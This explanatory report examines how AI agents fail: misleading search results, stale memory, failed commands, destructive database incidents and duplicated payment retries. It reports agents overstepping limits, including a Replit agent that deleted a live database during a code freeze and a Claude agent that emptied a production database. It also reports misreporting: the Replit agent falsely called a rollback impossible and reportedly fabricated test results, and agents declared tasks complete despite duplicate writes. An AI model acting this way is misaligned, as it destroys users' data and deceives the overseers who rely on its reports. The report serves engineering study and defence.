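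When the false answer was plausible, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, the models repeated it in 68.0% of cases on average. They repeated invented names and implausible figures in 36.9% of cases, and answers to different questions, such as "11" as the chancellor's name, in 12.6%.

The 68.0% figure overstates the model's fault, because an agent that doesn't know the current chancellor has good reason to trust a search. A fairer measure counts only questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool. Plausible false results replaced 56.4% of those correct answers. Yang and colleagues also tested four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) on a subset of the questions. All four adopted the plausible false answer about half the time, and it replaced 33.3% to 40.0% of the answers they had gotten right without the tool.

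Information about the source made little difference. Yang and colleagues labelled the false results as coming from Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X and told six of the models to take the labels into account. Average adoption ranged from 71.1% for X to 72.4% for Wikipedia. With explicit reliability labels, it was 70.3% for "Low" and 74.9% for "High".

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* reports a related weakness in small models. The models in this 2026 study had instructions to answer when the retrieved passages supported an answer and to abstain when the answer was missing or misleading. When the passages were partly degraded but still supported an answer, exact matches among answered questions fell only from 56.9% to 54.9%. The instruction failed when a passage contained a plausible false answer, because such a passage looks like sufficient context.

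Agents do much better when the rest of the evidence is sound. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* started with successful runs on questions that require several lookups, replaced one important tool result with a wrong or irrelevant one, and left all later results unaltered, as if the agent had read a single bad page. Across 3,175 such runs on three models, 87.5% of the judged runs still reached the correct answer. Yang and colleagues instead used the same false answer throughout each question, so searching again could return it, as can happen when an outdated policy has been copied across a company's website.

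In *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence*, Sheng, Wang and Zhou (2026) tested agents on operational decisions, such as which backup to restore, whether to clean up a workspace and where to upload a payment report. In the upload example, a notice falsely claims that the usual address is obsolete and recommends another. Agents could have checked the claim they were given in every case, but they made the wrong choice in 3,206 of 3,850 runs (83.3%).

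| Model and harness | Runs that took the wrong path |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw | 96.4% |

These rates come from a stress test and don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. Sheng and colleagues used the results of earlier runs to design later cases. They also treat the misleading claims as an adversary's work, although a stale web page could contain the same text. The averages hide large differences between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never took the wrong path when deciding on a database migration, but always did when choosing the source for a billing ledger. In one migration run they examined closely, the agent read a downloaded helper script before running it, recognised that the script would overwrite the decision, and checked the authoritative records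 first.

### Choosing among hundreds of tools

Agents with many tools may have to search for the ones they need. The descriptions of the 300-odd tools in ComplexMCP take up about 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The harness resends them with every call to the model, so a typical task with 12 calls uses about 360,000 tokens on descriptions. Retrieving only the relevant descriptions uses far fewer tokens, but if the search misses a necessary tool, the task can become impossible.

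Li and colleagues compared four ways of giving an agent tools on 47 tasks. In the first, the prompt listed every tool. In the second, the agent could search for tools whenever it needed one. In the other two, the harness searched once at the start, using the text of the task, and supplied the top 60 matches in one case and the top 30 in the other.

| Tools available to the agent | Gemini 3 Flash: tasks completed | Claude Opus 4: tasks completed |
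|---|---|---|
| All tools listed | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| Agent searches as needed | 36.9% | 25.5% |
| Best 60 matches | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| Best 30 matches | 13.5% | 11.3% |

People working with the full set of tools completed 93.6%.

Li and colleagues attribute the losses to dependencies between tools. Before an agent can send a message in one of the simulated apps, it may have to look up the recipient's identifier and unblock the contact. A request to message a friend resembles the description of the tool that sends messages, but not that of the tool that unblocks contacts. The search therefore finds the tool for the last step and misses the tools for the steps before it. Li and colleagues searched with a small embedding model, and a better one might narrow the gap.

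The missing tools also led to more failed calls. With 30 tools, Gemini 3 Flash made 6.5 calls per task that failed during execution, compared with 0.7 when it had all of them. It made fewer unintended changes to the apps in total with 30 tools, but only because it got less done. For every 100 correct changes, it made about 13 unintended ones with 30 tools and 5 with the full list.

In Shi and colleagues' bank benchmark, 51 of the tools are mentioned only in the documents, so an agent that never finds the right document doesn't learn that the tool it needs exists.

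### Notes that outlast the task

Many agents save notes and read them back in later tasks. If the shop's agent misses the exception for sale items and saves the note "all customers can return goods within 60 days", one bad search can affect every later request about a sale item until someone corrects the note. A correct note can also go out of date.

*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested four small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on choices such as which meeting room to book. In 150 scenarios, an outdated note was the only source, and the models followed it 92% to 100% of the time. In another 150, the prompt also contained the current value from an authoritative tool, such as a calendar. The smallest model still followed a plain outdated note in 19% of these cases, but the three larger ones almost never did.

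The order reversed when Hu and Ramachandran made the note look more credible, mainly by giving it a newer date than the calendar entry. In the strongest version, the smallest model followed the note 63% of the time and the largest followed it every time. Making the note just one day newer caused most of the change. The larger models could read the dates correctly, so they seem to have applied a sensible rule, trusting newer information, to a misleading date.

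Such dates can arise by accident when an agent copies a value from an old web page into a note. The note carries today's date, so it looks newer than a correct record from last month. A memory system can reduce this risk by storing the original source's date as well as the note's. Labelling the text as a note also helped by removing the jump that the newer date had caused.

These were small models reading fixed text, with no working memory system. Hu and Ramachandran also cite STALE, a benchmark of 400 scenarios about outdated memories, on which the best model scored 55.2%.

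### Amazon's outdated wiki

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, citing the Financial Times. One of them kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours.

Amazon has confirmed that one of the incidents it reviewed involved an engineer who followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". It has not said which incident this was, so the six-hour outage may have had nothing to do with the wiki. It also has not described the advice or the change the engineer made.

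In the same statement, Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI" and blames systems that let an engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. Both accounts could be true if an old page led to bad advice, an engineer acted on it, and weak safeguards let the damage spread. Amazon also denies that AI-written code caused any of the incidents. But according to the Financial Times, an internal document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a longer series of incidents until someone deleted the reference before the review meeting.

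In this case, the error still affected the action even though the retrieved text went through a person first. Amazon has since updated its internal guidance.

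## What happens when code the agent runs fails or does something unexpected?

Unlike reading an outdated page, running a command can change the shop's records even when the command fails, so the agent has to work out the state of the machine before it continues. It infers which folders exist, which steps have finished and which database is connected from the tool results and its own earlier commands. If one of these inferences is wrong, the agent may run a command that destroys data, even though the same command would have been safe had the inference been correct.

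### What a finished command tells the agent

When a command ends, the harness receives an exit status, a number that is by convention 0 for success and anything else for failure. The command may also have printed text on two separate channels, standard output for results and standard error for error messages. If it changed files or records, the agent discovers this only by checking.

Suppose the shop's agent imports new orders with `python import_orders.py | tail -n 5`. The vertical bar passes the script's output to `tail`, which keeps the last five lines. By default, common shells such as Bash report the exit status of the last command in a pipeline. If the import crashes, `tail` still succeeds, so the harness receives a 0. The error message goes to standard error, so a harness that collects only standard output misses it. The agent then sees a success code and a few ordinary lines of output,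 with no sign that the import failed.

An exit status can also suggest a fault where there is none. The search command `grep` exits with 1 when it finds no match, which may be the result the agent was checking for. An agent that treats every exit status of 1 as a failure may try to fix something that works.

Many harnesses shorten long output to save room in the conversation, which can remove information the agent needs. Keeping only the first 200 lines of a 3,000-line test log can cut the list of failed tests at the end, while keeping only the last 200 can cut an early warning that the tests are running against the wrong database. In a Hacker News discussion copied by the website frontpage, one programmer described coding agents that did not detect that a terminal command had failed, and others that received output too short to be useful. Empty output is also ambiguous. Many commands print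 nothing when they succeed, so the agent can't tell from an empty result whether the command worked or the harness lost its error message.

The agent's knowledge of a file also goes out of date, since it reflects only the last time the agent read the file. The harness may since have dropped part of that text from the conversation. Another programmer in the same discussion described how GitHub Copilot garbled a file while editing it, deleted it and tried to rewrite it from memory, but too little of the original was left in the conversation.

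### Half-finished scripts and wrong targets

When a script stops partway through, its exit code shows that it failed but not how far it got, which the agent needs to know before running it again. Suppose the agent writes a script that raises the prices of 500 products by 10%, saving each one as it goes, and the connection drops after 300. If the agent assumes nothing changed and reruns the script, those 300 prices end up 21% above their original level (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21), so a $20 mug costs $24.20 instead of $22. The second run finishes normally and exits with 0, the code for success, even though 300 prices are now wrong.

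Rerunning the script would have been safe if the script had been idempotent, for example if it had calculated each new price from a saved list of the old ones. A database transaction, which applies either all of a set of changes or none of them, would have prevented the half-finished state.

A command can also run correctly but in the wrong folder. For example, `cd tmp; rm -rf *` is meant to enter a folder of temporary files and empty it. The semicolon makes the shell run `rm` even if `cd` fails, so if there is no `tmp` folder, `rm` deletes the contents of the current folder instead. With `cd tmp && rm -rf *`, `rm` runs only if `cd` succeeds. Some harnesses also start every command in a fresh shell, so a `cd` in one tool call has no effect on the next.

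Databases carry the same risk. Programs usually read the database's address from a setting with a name like `DATABASE_URL`, so the same command can run against a test copy or the live records. The model may be given only the setting's name. If the setting points to the live database, no tool has failed, the exit status is 0 and the output is accurate.

Error messages sometimes make a failure worse by showing how to bypass a safeguard. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, quotes one such message from a database tool: "Use the --accept-data-loss flag to ignore the data loss warnings". An agent trying to get a command to succeed may take this as the next step. In one case Madden cites, an agent asked to change a single field dropped 87 tables, because the project's settings file pointed at the live database and the tool didn't check for this.

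### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, lost a folder of coding experiments while trying out Gemini CLI on a Windows computer. Gupta, the only witness, described himself as a curious product manager and not a developer, according to a Mashable report quoted on Slashdot.

Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files in it to a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The agent correctly replied that it could not rename the folder it was in, and proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files. The table follows the commands in Gupta's account and adds what Hacker News readers took from the record he posted. In Windows commands, `..` means the folder one level up and `*` means every file in the current folder.

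| Command | What the agent then assumed | What Gupta found or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir`, to create "anuraag_xyz project" one level up | The new folder exists | The folder was never created |
| `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"` | The files are in the new folder | The files had left the old folder, and there was no new folder to hold them |
| Further moves, for the subfolders that were still there | The subfolders have followed the files | The old folder ended up empty |
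| Searches, and an attempt to undo the moves | The files can be found and put back | The agent found nothing |

The agent's first mistake was assuming that the new folder existed. It later wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently", but that was a guess. One Hacker News reader pointed out that a nonzero exit status would normally reveal the failure, and wondered whether Gemini CLI had blocked the command because the new folder was outside the project folder. The agent said several times that it could only see files inside the project folder. Nobody has established why the command failed, or whether the agent received any sign that it had.

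How the files disappeared is also disputed. AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), a stored copy of a report by the news site WinBuzzer, repeats Gupta's explanation that the Windows `move` command treats a destination that doesn't exist as a new name for the file. On this account, the first file would have been renamed "anuraag_xyz project", and each later file would have replaced the one before it, leaving only the last.

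Several readers doubted this. One wrote that `move` stops with an error when told to move several files to a single name. Others noted that it normally asks before overwriting a file, though not when it runs from a batch script. A third objection was that the last file should have survived under the new name, but the output Gupta posted shows no such file. Gupta had warned that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had written the technical analysis with the help of AI. The evidence that the files were lost is therefore his own account, and overwriting is one possible explanation.

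The check that would have stopped the loss doesn't depend on which explanation is right. Between creating the folder and moving the files, the agent could have run:

`dir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`

This lists the folder's contents, or returns an error if the folder does not exist. It changes nothing, and every file was still in its original place at that point. If the harness had refused to let the agent look there, that would also have been a good reason not to move files there. Engineers call this a read-after-write check because the program reads back what it has just written before relying on it.

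Ending the destination in the `move` command with a backslash would have helped too. One reader showed that Windows then treats the destination as a folder, and if the folder is missing, the command reports that the path can't be found and that it moved 0 files. Some tools now make such checks themselves. Madden describes how Prisma 8, the latest version of a tool for managing databases, adds a column for phone numbers. It confirms that the column is missing, adds it, then confirms that it exists, and aborts the change if the last check fails.

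There is no report that Gupta recovered the files. He had been comparing Gemini CLI with Claude Code and decided he would pay for Claude. But other readers had similar stories about Claude. One said Claude Sonnet 4 deleted an entire source file when asked to remove one function.

### Replit's agent and the live database

A few days before Gupta's loss, an agent made by Replit, a platform where people build and host software by describing what they want, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, and had spent nine days building an app with the agent. Fortune (2025), citing his social media posts, reported that the database held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that he had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent changes to the live system. AI Incident Database's *Vibe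 coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), a copy of The Register's report, also cites Lemkin as its source.

This case is better confirmed than Gupta's, because the company admitted the central fact. According to SFist (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, which he called "unacceptable" and said "should never be possible". Production is the live system that customers use, and development is the version where programmers try out changes.

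Masad's statement doesn't give the command or explain why the agent ran it. The agent may have mistaken the live records for test data, since it was working in development and nothing separated the development database from the live one. Either way, it had reason to stop, because Lemkin had told it to show all proposed changes before making them and the freeze prohibited changes to either database. The freeze evidently didn't prevent the agent from making changes.

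The agent wrote that it had "panicked". A model writes such an explanation afterwards, when someone asks, and it can be plausible without describing what produced the command. Some of the programmers on Hacker News thought these explanations were useless, because a model asked about an invented conversation will explain actions it never took. Another replied that the model can at least reread the conversation, which is often long and sometimes hidden from the user. On that view, an agent's account is somewhat useful for finding out which commands ran but much less useful for finding out why.

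A better-documented error came after the deletion, when the agent told Lemkin that a rollback, meaning a return to an earlier saved state, was impossible. But according to Replit's own documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback discards all changes made since the chosen checkpoint, including "any database changes". Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. A news report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* also says the data was recovered, but credits Replit with recovering it. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, he might have started rebuilding the database by hand when he could still restore it.

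The agent also reportedly fabricated data and test results, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* incident summary. Masad offered Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would separate development from production databases and improve its rollback feature.

### Claude Opus 5 and the database that Prisma emptied

A year later, a much stronger model made a similar mistake. In late July 2026, an anonymous Reddit user let Claude Opus 5 work on a personal website in Claude Code's "ultracode" mode. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, cites the user's post as saying that the agent had direct access to the site's live database, hosted by Supabase, and permission to run commands and fix problems with the database's structure by itself. The agent emptied the database within about ten minutes.

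The destructive command was `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. To do this, Prisma may need to replay the project's migrations, the files that record each past change to the structure. It replays them in a *shadow database*, which Prisma's *About the shadow database* describes as a second, temporary database. Prisma usually creates and deletes this database automatically, but some hosting companies don't allow that, so the user has to supply the address of a spare database.

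The agent supplied the address of the live database. The damage then followed from the ordinary operation of the tool:

1. Prisma emptied the database at that address, as it does at the start of every such run, without asking for confirmation.
2. It rebuilt the tables from the project's migration files, which were out of date.
3. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, disappeared altogether, because the old migration files did not mention them.

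The reset affected all 22 tables. The site lost almost 130 entries about software tools, 21 saved comparisons, and its users, reviews and likes. The agent then wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, and soon told the user that the database was destroyed and that it was to blame.

Antipov says the agent mistook the live database for a temporary one. The public details also fit the agent wrongly believing that `migrate diff` only reads, so the address would do no harm. The agent had evidence against both beliefs. It was using the address of the site's real database, and Prisma's documentation warns against using the same address for the main and shadow databases because that might delete all the data.

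People make this mistake as well. Three users of the hosting company Railway reported it on the company's help forum, and none mentioned an agent. azarapersi's *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake* describes a healthy database with 66 applied migrations that ended up with no tables. In bushmasterhtps's *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, the command passed the setting `$DATABASE_URL`, so the live address did not appear in the command itself. In yousefnijim's *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*, all 37 tables were still in place with the correct structure, so a check that only counted tables would have missed the data loss. The user believed that Prisma had dropped and recreated every table.

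These reports support Madden's argument that such losses are "tool failures" more than agent failures. Madden was promoting Prisma 8, which has no shadow database. Prisma had already tried a narrower safeguard, announced in *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands &amp; More*. When the tool detects that an agent such as Claude Code is running it, it asks for explicit confirmation before the command `prisma migrate reset`. But a safeguard tied to one command's name doesn't cover other commands with the same effect, such as `migrate diff`, which has a different purpose but empties the shadow database as a normal part of its work.

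Antipov puts more weight on access, since the agent could run destructive commands on the live system without a restricted role or anyone's approval. The two explanations are compatible, because the tool could empty a database if given one wrong address, and the user had given the agent an address with full rights.

Most of the content survived in backups and other sources, and the user rebuilt the rest. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the event to 28 July and traces it to the same Reddit user, so the published reports all rely on one person's account. One report it lists dates the event to early August, but that can't be right because Antipov's article appeared on 30 July.

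### How common is such damage?

Cases like these prove that an agent can destroy data by accident and show some of the ways it can happen. They aren't enough to estimate how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar tasks ended without trouble, and people are more likely to post about a lost database than a routine migration.

Some widely shared stories are also hard to confirm. In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported a developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, but the only source was a Reddit post that has since been deleted. In October, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) repeated a claim by a newspaper's unnamed sources that an AI agent had erased a finished season of the Swedish reality series *The Challenge*. The broadcaster's investigation blamed human error and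 found that no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026).

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security company Cyera, presents 188 cases in which agents did harm without any attacker, including the deletion at the company PocketOS. It puts 65 incidents in its deletion category. Cyera started with 7,246 raw records from incident databases, the security press and practitioners' reports, used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group them, and then reviewed the results by hand.

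This count comes from Cyera, which sells products that control what agents can do. Its figures are also inconsistent, since the conclusion refers to 344 verified cases. Records entered those sources only when someone thought something had gone wrong, so dividing 188 by 7,246 to get 2.6% doesn't give a failure rate. Cyera says its collection leans towards public and dramatic incidents and probably misses harm that leaves no trace. For example, the shop might not notice for months that 300 of its prices are 10% too high, whereas a deleted database is obvious within minutes.

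Benchmarks record runs with and without errors, so the two can be compared. In *Beyond Final Code* (2025), Zhi Chen, Wei Ma and Lingxiao Jiang analysed 3,977 trajectories from eight leading coding agents trying to fix 500 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench. Agents solved fewer problems and needed more reasoning when their code produced Python errors along the way. This link doesn't prove that the errors caused the failures, because a hard problem can produce both.

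The most common errors included `ModuleNotFoundError`, which means Python can't find a library the code needs, and `TypeError`, which means the code used the wrong kind of value, such as text instead of a number. Errors from the operating system and from databases were less routine and took considerably more work to fix. One example is `IntegrityError`, which occurs when a database rejects a change that would break its rules.

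With all of these faults, Python stops and reports the problem, so the agent can read the message and try again. The command that emptied the Supabase database would not have appeared in such a count, because Prisma executed it as written.

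## What happens when an external service times out, changes or half-completes a request?

After a command fails on its own machine, an agent can usually list the files to see what changed. It can't inspect the computers that run an external service, such as a payment company's software. It knows only what the service sends back, and sometimes the service sends no response.

### What a timeout leaves open

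When `issue_refund` times out, the shop's agent can't tell which of at least four situations it is in:

- The request never reached the payment service, so no money moved.
- The service paid the refund, but its reply got lost.
- The service did part of the work. For example, it paid the customer but never marked the order as refunded.
- The request is still in a queue, and the service will carry it out later.

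When a request times out, the agent should repeat it if the service never received it, leave it alone if the service completed it, finish the missing part if the service completed only some of it, and wait if the service is still processing it. The timeout alone doesn't show which of these happened. A server error such as HTTP 500 can leave the same doubt, because a service may crash just after saving a payment.

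Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 payments and 200 time out, but 100 of those went through anyway. If the agent retries all 200, it makes 100 duplicate payments, and if it retries none, 100 customers don't get their money. No fixed rule about retrying handles both groups correctly, so the agent needs either more information or a request it can safely repeat.

### How an idempotency key prevents the second payment

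An idempotency key is a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request. In the refund task it works like this:

1. The harness creates a unique key for the refund and saves it before sending anything.
2. It sends the key along with the order number and the amount, $16.20.
3. The payment service has never seen the key, so it pays the refund and stores the key together with the result, R-552.
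4. The reply gets lost, and the call times out.
5. The harness repeats the request with the same key.
6. The service finds the key in its records, pays nothing and returns the stored result, R-552.

If the first request had never arrived, the service would receive the key for the first time in step 6 and pay then. Retrying is therefore right in both cases. In the example of 10,000 payments, both the 100 duplicates and the 100 missing payments disappear.

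Every retry of a refund has to use the same key, and each new refund needs its own. If the harness makes a new key for each retry, the service treats the retry as a separate refund. If it uses the order number alone, the service may reject a legitimate second refund when another mug from the same order breaks. The payment company Stripe also rejects a request that reuses a key with different details, so a retry with a changed amount fails. The technique is much older than language model agents. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) cites Pat Helland's 2012 article on idempotence and Malcolm Featonby's 2020 guide for Amazon.

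An idempotency key prevents a second payment, but someone still has to find out whether the first one happened. This matters if the harness crashes after sending the request. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested a harness that recorded each action in a ledger before sending it with a key, then queried the target system after a crash to find out what had happened. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, this harness caused no duplicates, while simpler ones caused 117. When Xu switched off only the post-crash check, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the harness could not determine whether the action had taken place.

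The full set of safeguards ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest harness. It also did not mark an action as finished without a saved record, so when Xu made record saving fail, 75 of 100 trials stayed unresolved. Xu replayed stored model replies against a small test database, so the results describe the harness, not how a model would behave.

### How often do agents repeat a write?

Li's study tests nine language models on LIMBO, a set of six simulated services for tasks such as billing customers, sending email and deploying software. LIMBO introduces a fault into a chosen request, and a program then counts what the services did. The count includes every execution, so a double charge is still a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. Li ran 25,930 trials in September 2026.

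The table gives the share of runs with a duplicate. The first column of results combines three faults that the agent can resolve by checking the service's records immediately: a lost reply, a server error after a successful write, and a batch that stopped halfway. The second column covers requests that timed out but that the service carried out 90 seconds later. The third covers requests that the network delivered twice while the agent saw an ordinary success message.

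| Model | Fault that a lookup resolves | Request still in progress | Request delivered twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 (incomplete set of runs) | 83% | 84% | 85% |

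The first column shows a real difference in ability. After a timeout, the stronger models usually checked whether the write had gone through before repeating it. When the fault was a lost reply, the six strongest models duplicated the write in only 0.5% of runs. Every task ended with a request that each action happen exactly once, which helped. Without that request, the duplicate rate for faults in the first column rose from 4% to 7% for the stronger models and from 29% to 51% for the weaker ones.

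Checking whether a write succeeded before repeating it fails when the original request is still in progress. The agent finds no sign of the write and repeats it, and then the original goes through as well. GPT-6 Astra did much better than the other models in this case but still duplicated a quarter of the writes.

The third column hardly varies between models because the models get no error to react to. Only a key sent with the first request can help, and only two of the eleven kinds of write in LIMBO that needed a key accepted one. The 74% therefore mostly reflects how Li built the services. These rates don't measure how often duplicates occur in ordinary use, since Li deliberately caused a fault in each of these runs.

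Li then let every such write accept a key and changed nothing else. Agents attached keys in 98% of the runs with faults, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4% across the four models in this test. Agents repeated an unfinished request with its original key in 432 cases, and none of these led to a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the retry, for instance by adding `-retry1` to it. A harness can prevent both mistakes by creating the key itself and reusing it on every retry.

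The harness otherwise made little difference. Without the extra keys, GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes, Codex CLI and a bare loop had duplicate rates between 26% and 30%. In the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of Li's runs with a duplicate, so a person who read only the final message would have had no reason to check for one.

### What to do when a service offers no key

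Some services offer another way to make a repeat harmless, the *conditional write*, which changes a record only if it is still in an expected state. The shop could ask its order service to mark an order as refunded only if its status is still "paid". Setting a value outright is also safer to repeat than raising or lowering it, as with the half-finished price update.

Without such an option, the agent can check whether the first request took effect before repeating it. This is enough after a lost reply if the records are up to date. For the half-finished batch, the agent should compare the saved rows with the intended ones and send only the missing ones.

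Li proves that checking before repeating a request cannot solve every case. After a timeout, the service may never carry out the request, or it may do so after the agent has finished checking. The checks return the same results in both cases, so the agent can't tell them apart. An agent that always completes the task in the first case must repeat the request at some point. It will also repeat it in the second case, where both requests will take effect.

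Waiting helps if the service states how long a request can stay in progress. In LIMBO, where unfinished requests always took effect after 90 seconds, a harness that waited at least two minutes before checking completed 99% of tasks without a duplicate. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, a harness that waited an hour completed only 84% without a duplicate, and an average task took about 50 simulated minutes. With keys, which the harness attached automatically, it completed 94%, and an average task took a minute and a half. Li chose these delays, but the same problem arises with any service that sets no upper limit.

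The last option is to stop and ask a person. In LIMBO, when the stronger models had no way to look up a write, they asked a simulated operator in 87% of the runs where the write had an effect despite a fault, and they duplicated 13% of those writes. They duplicated 28% of the writes they could look up immediately, because they trusted a lookup that missed requests still in progress. The simulated operator always knew what had happened, but a real employee would need access to the payment company's records to do as well.

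An extra safeguard can make an agent less careful. Li tried adding a layer, with a notice to the model that the layer would verify a write before repeating it. GPT-6 Sol then asked for help less often, and its duplicate rate for unfinished requests rose from 50% to 71% because, like the model, the layer couldn't detect those requests.

### Rate limits and retry storms

Repeating a lookup does no direct harm, but too many repeats can keep a failing service from recovering. Retries multiply when several layers of software retry independently. Suppose the model tries a failing lookup three times, the tool's wrapper makes three attempts each time, and the network library inside it makes three for each of those. One lookup can then become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls. If the tool were `issue_refund`, called without a key, and every payment went through but its reply was lost, the customer would receive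 27 refunds, or $437.40 for a $16.20 mug.

Developers can stack retries by accident, because many libraries retry by default. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's programming libraries repeat requests after several kinds of server error, and that a plugin for Google's agent framework retries a failed tool up to three times. They advise retrying only calls that just read data, are known to be idempotent, or go through a system that removes duplicates. Li found that when software below the model silently retried timeouts and server errors up to three times, the share of tasks completed without a duplicate fell from 72% to 50%. The model never saw the first error, so it could not check whether the request had already gone through.

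The simplest way to keep retries from multiplying is to let only one layer make them. That layer should also obey rate limits. When a client exceeds its rate limit, the service typically returns HTTP 429, sometimes with a header that gives the number of seconds to wait. An agent that retries sooner uses up more of its allowance and gets another refusal.

Many agents retrying on the same schedule can overload a service together. In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) describe running 100 agents in parallel to test a gateway, which is software that passes requests on to several model providers. When the provider returned a brief HTTP 502 error, all 100 agents retried after the same fixed interval and repeatedly hit the provider's rate limit together. The original fault soon passed, but 25% of the requests failed permanently.

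In a hypothetical example, a service accepts 25 requests a second, and 100 agents call it at the same time, each making up to three attempts one second apart. The service accepts 25 requests in each of the three seconds, and the remaining 25 agents give up. If the agents had spread their first attempts over ten seconds, about ten requests would have arrived each second, and nearly all would have succeeded the first time.

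*Exponential backoff* spreads retries out by making each wait longer than the last, for example 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds. Agents that fail at the same time would still retry at the same time, because they all wait 1 second and then 2. So engineers add *jitter*, which makes each agent wait a random time between zero and the wait that backoff sets.

Backoff delays retries, but a large group of clients can still make many of them during a long outage. A *retry budget* limits that number. Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* describes a rule that lets a client retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. If every request failed and clients tried each one three times, the load would triple without the budget but grow by only about a tenth with it.

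A *circuit breaker*, which Michael Nygard popularised in the 2007 book *Release It!*, temporarily stops calls to a failing service. After, say, five failures in a row, the breaker "opens", and the harness immediately returns an error for any further call, without contacting the service. After 30 seconds, it lets one trial request through. If that succeeds, normal traffic resumes; otherwise, the wait starts again.

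All of these limits have to count the model's own retries as well as the network library's, because a model can write the same tool call again. The immediate error should also indicate that the service is unavailable and when to try again. How well models act on such messages is a separate question. None of these techniques prevents duplicates, so retrying a payment request after a random delay can still result in a second payment.

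### Successful replies with the wrong contents

A successful HTTP status code doesn't always mean that the service did what the agent asked. Code 202 means that the service has accepted a request but may not have carried it out. A batch request can return 200 even if some of its items failed, with the failures listed in the body of the reply. Services that use the query language GraphQL also often return 200 with an error message in the body. If the wrapper checks only the code and passes on "success", the agent won't see the errors that the service reported.

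Pandey and Singh found such a fault in the same gateway. Two processes handling one conversation each read its history, added a new turn and saved the result. The second save overwrote the first, so a turn was lost. Every request returned 200, and the usual measures of speed and errors looked normal. They noticed only because a test of whether the model stayed in character gave unexpectedly low scores. They also cite a bug report in which a gateway mixed up the numbering of tool calls that arrived in pieces and merged two calls, which the model had written correctly, into one garbled call.

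Services usually return long lists in pages, and even an agent that reads every page can miss records if its own actions change the list. Suppose 250 orders await a refund and the service shows 100 per page. The agent refunds the first 100, and those orders leave the list. It then asks for page 2, which now starts at order 201. It refunds the last 50, finds page 3 empty and stops. It has skipped orders 101 to 200 without receiving an error message. The agent can avoid this by collecting all 250 order numbers before issuing any refunds.

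Old copies of data are especially dangerous just after a write. A service may save a new record immediately but take a minute or two to show it in search results. In LIMBO, when a reply was lost and the agent checked before repeating the write, it still created a duplicate in 13.4% of runs if the lookup was out of date, compared with 0.8% if it was current. When Li removed all mention of these delays from the tool descriptions, duplicates rose from 22% to 34% in a matched set of runs.

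### When the interface changes

A service's owner can change its interface while the agent's instructions stay the same. If the order service renames `total_paid` to `amount_paid`, a strict wrapper reports a missing field, but a lenient one may fill in zero, so the customer gets a refund of $0.00. It is worse when a field keeps its name but changes its meaning. If `total_paid` switches from dollars to cents, the service returns 4860 for the three mugs, and the refund for one of them comes to $1,620 instead of $16.20. As with the stale total, schema validation doesn't catch this.

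Agents also rely on outdated assumptions in *skills*, which are saved instructions for tasks such as deploying a website. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts the changes that break skills into eight types, including moved web addresses, renamed data fields, new login methods and withdrawn functions. Its tool, SkillGuard, uses a language model to list what a skill depends on in the outside world, then checks only those items. For example, it checks a version number in an installation command but not one in a comment.

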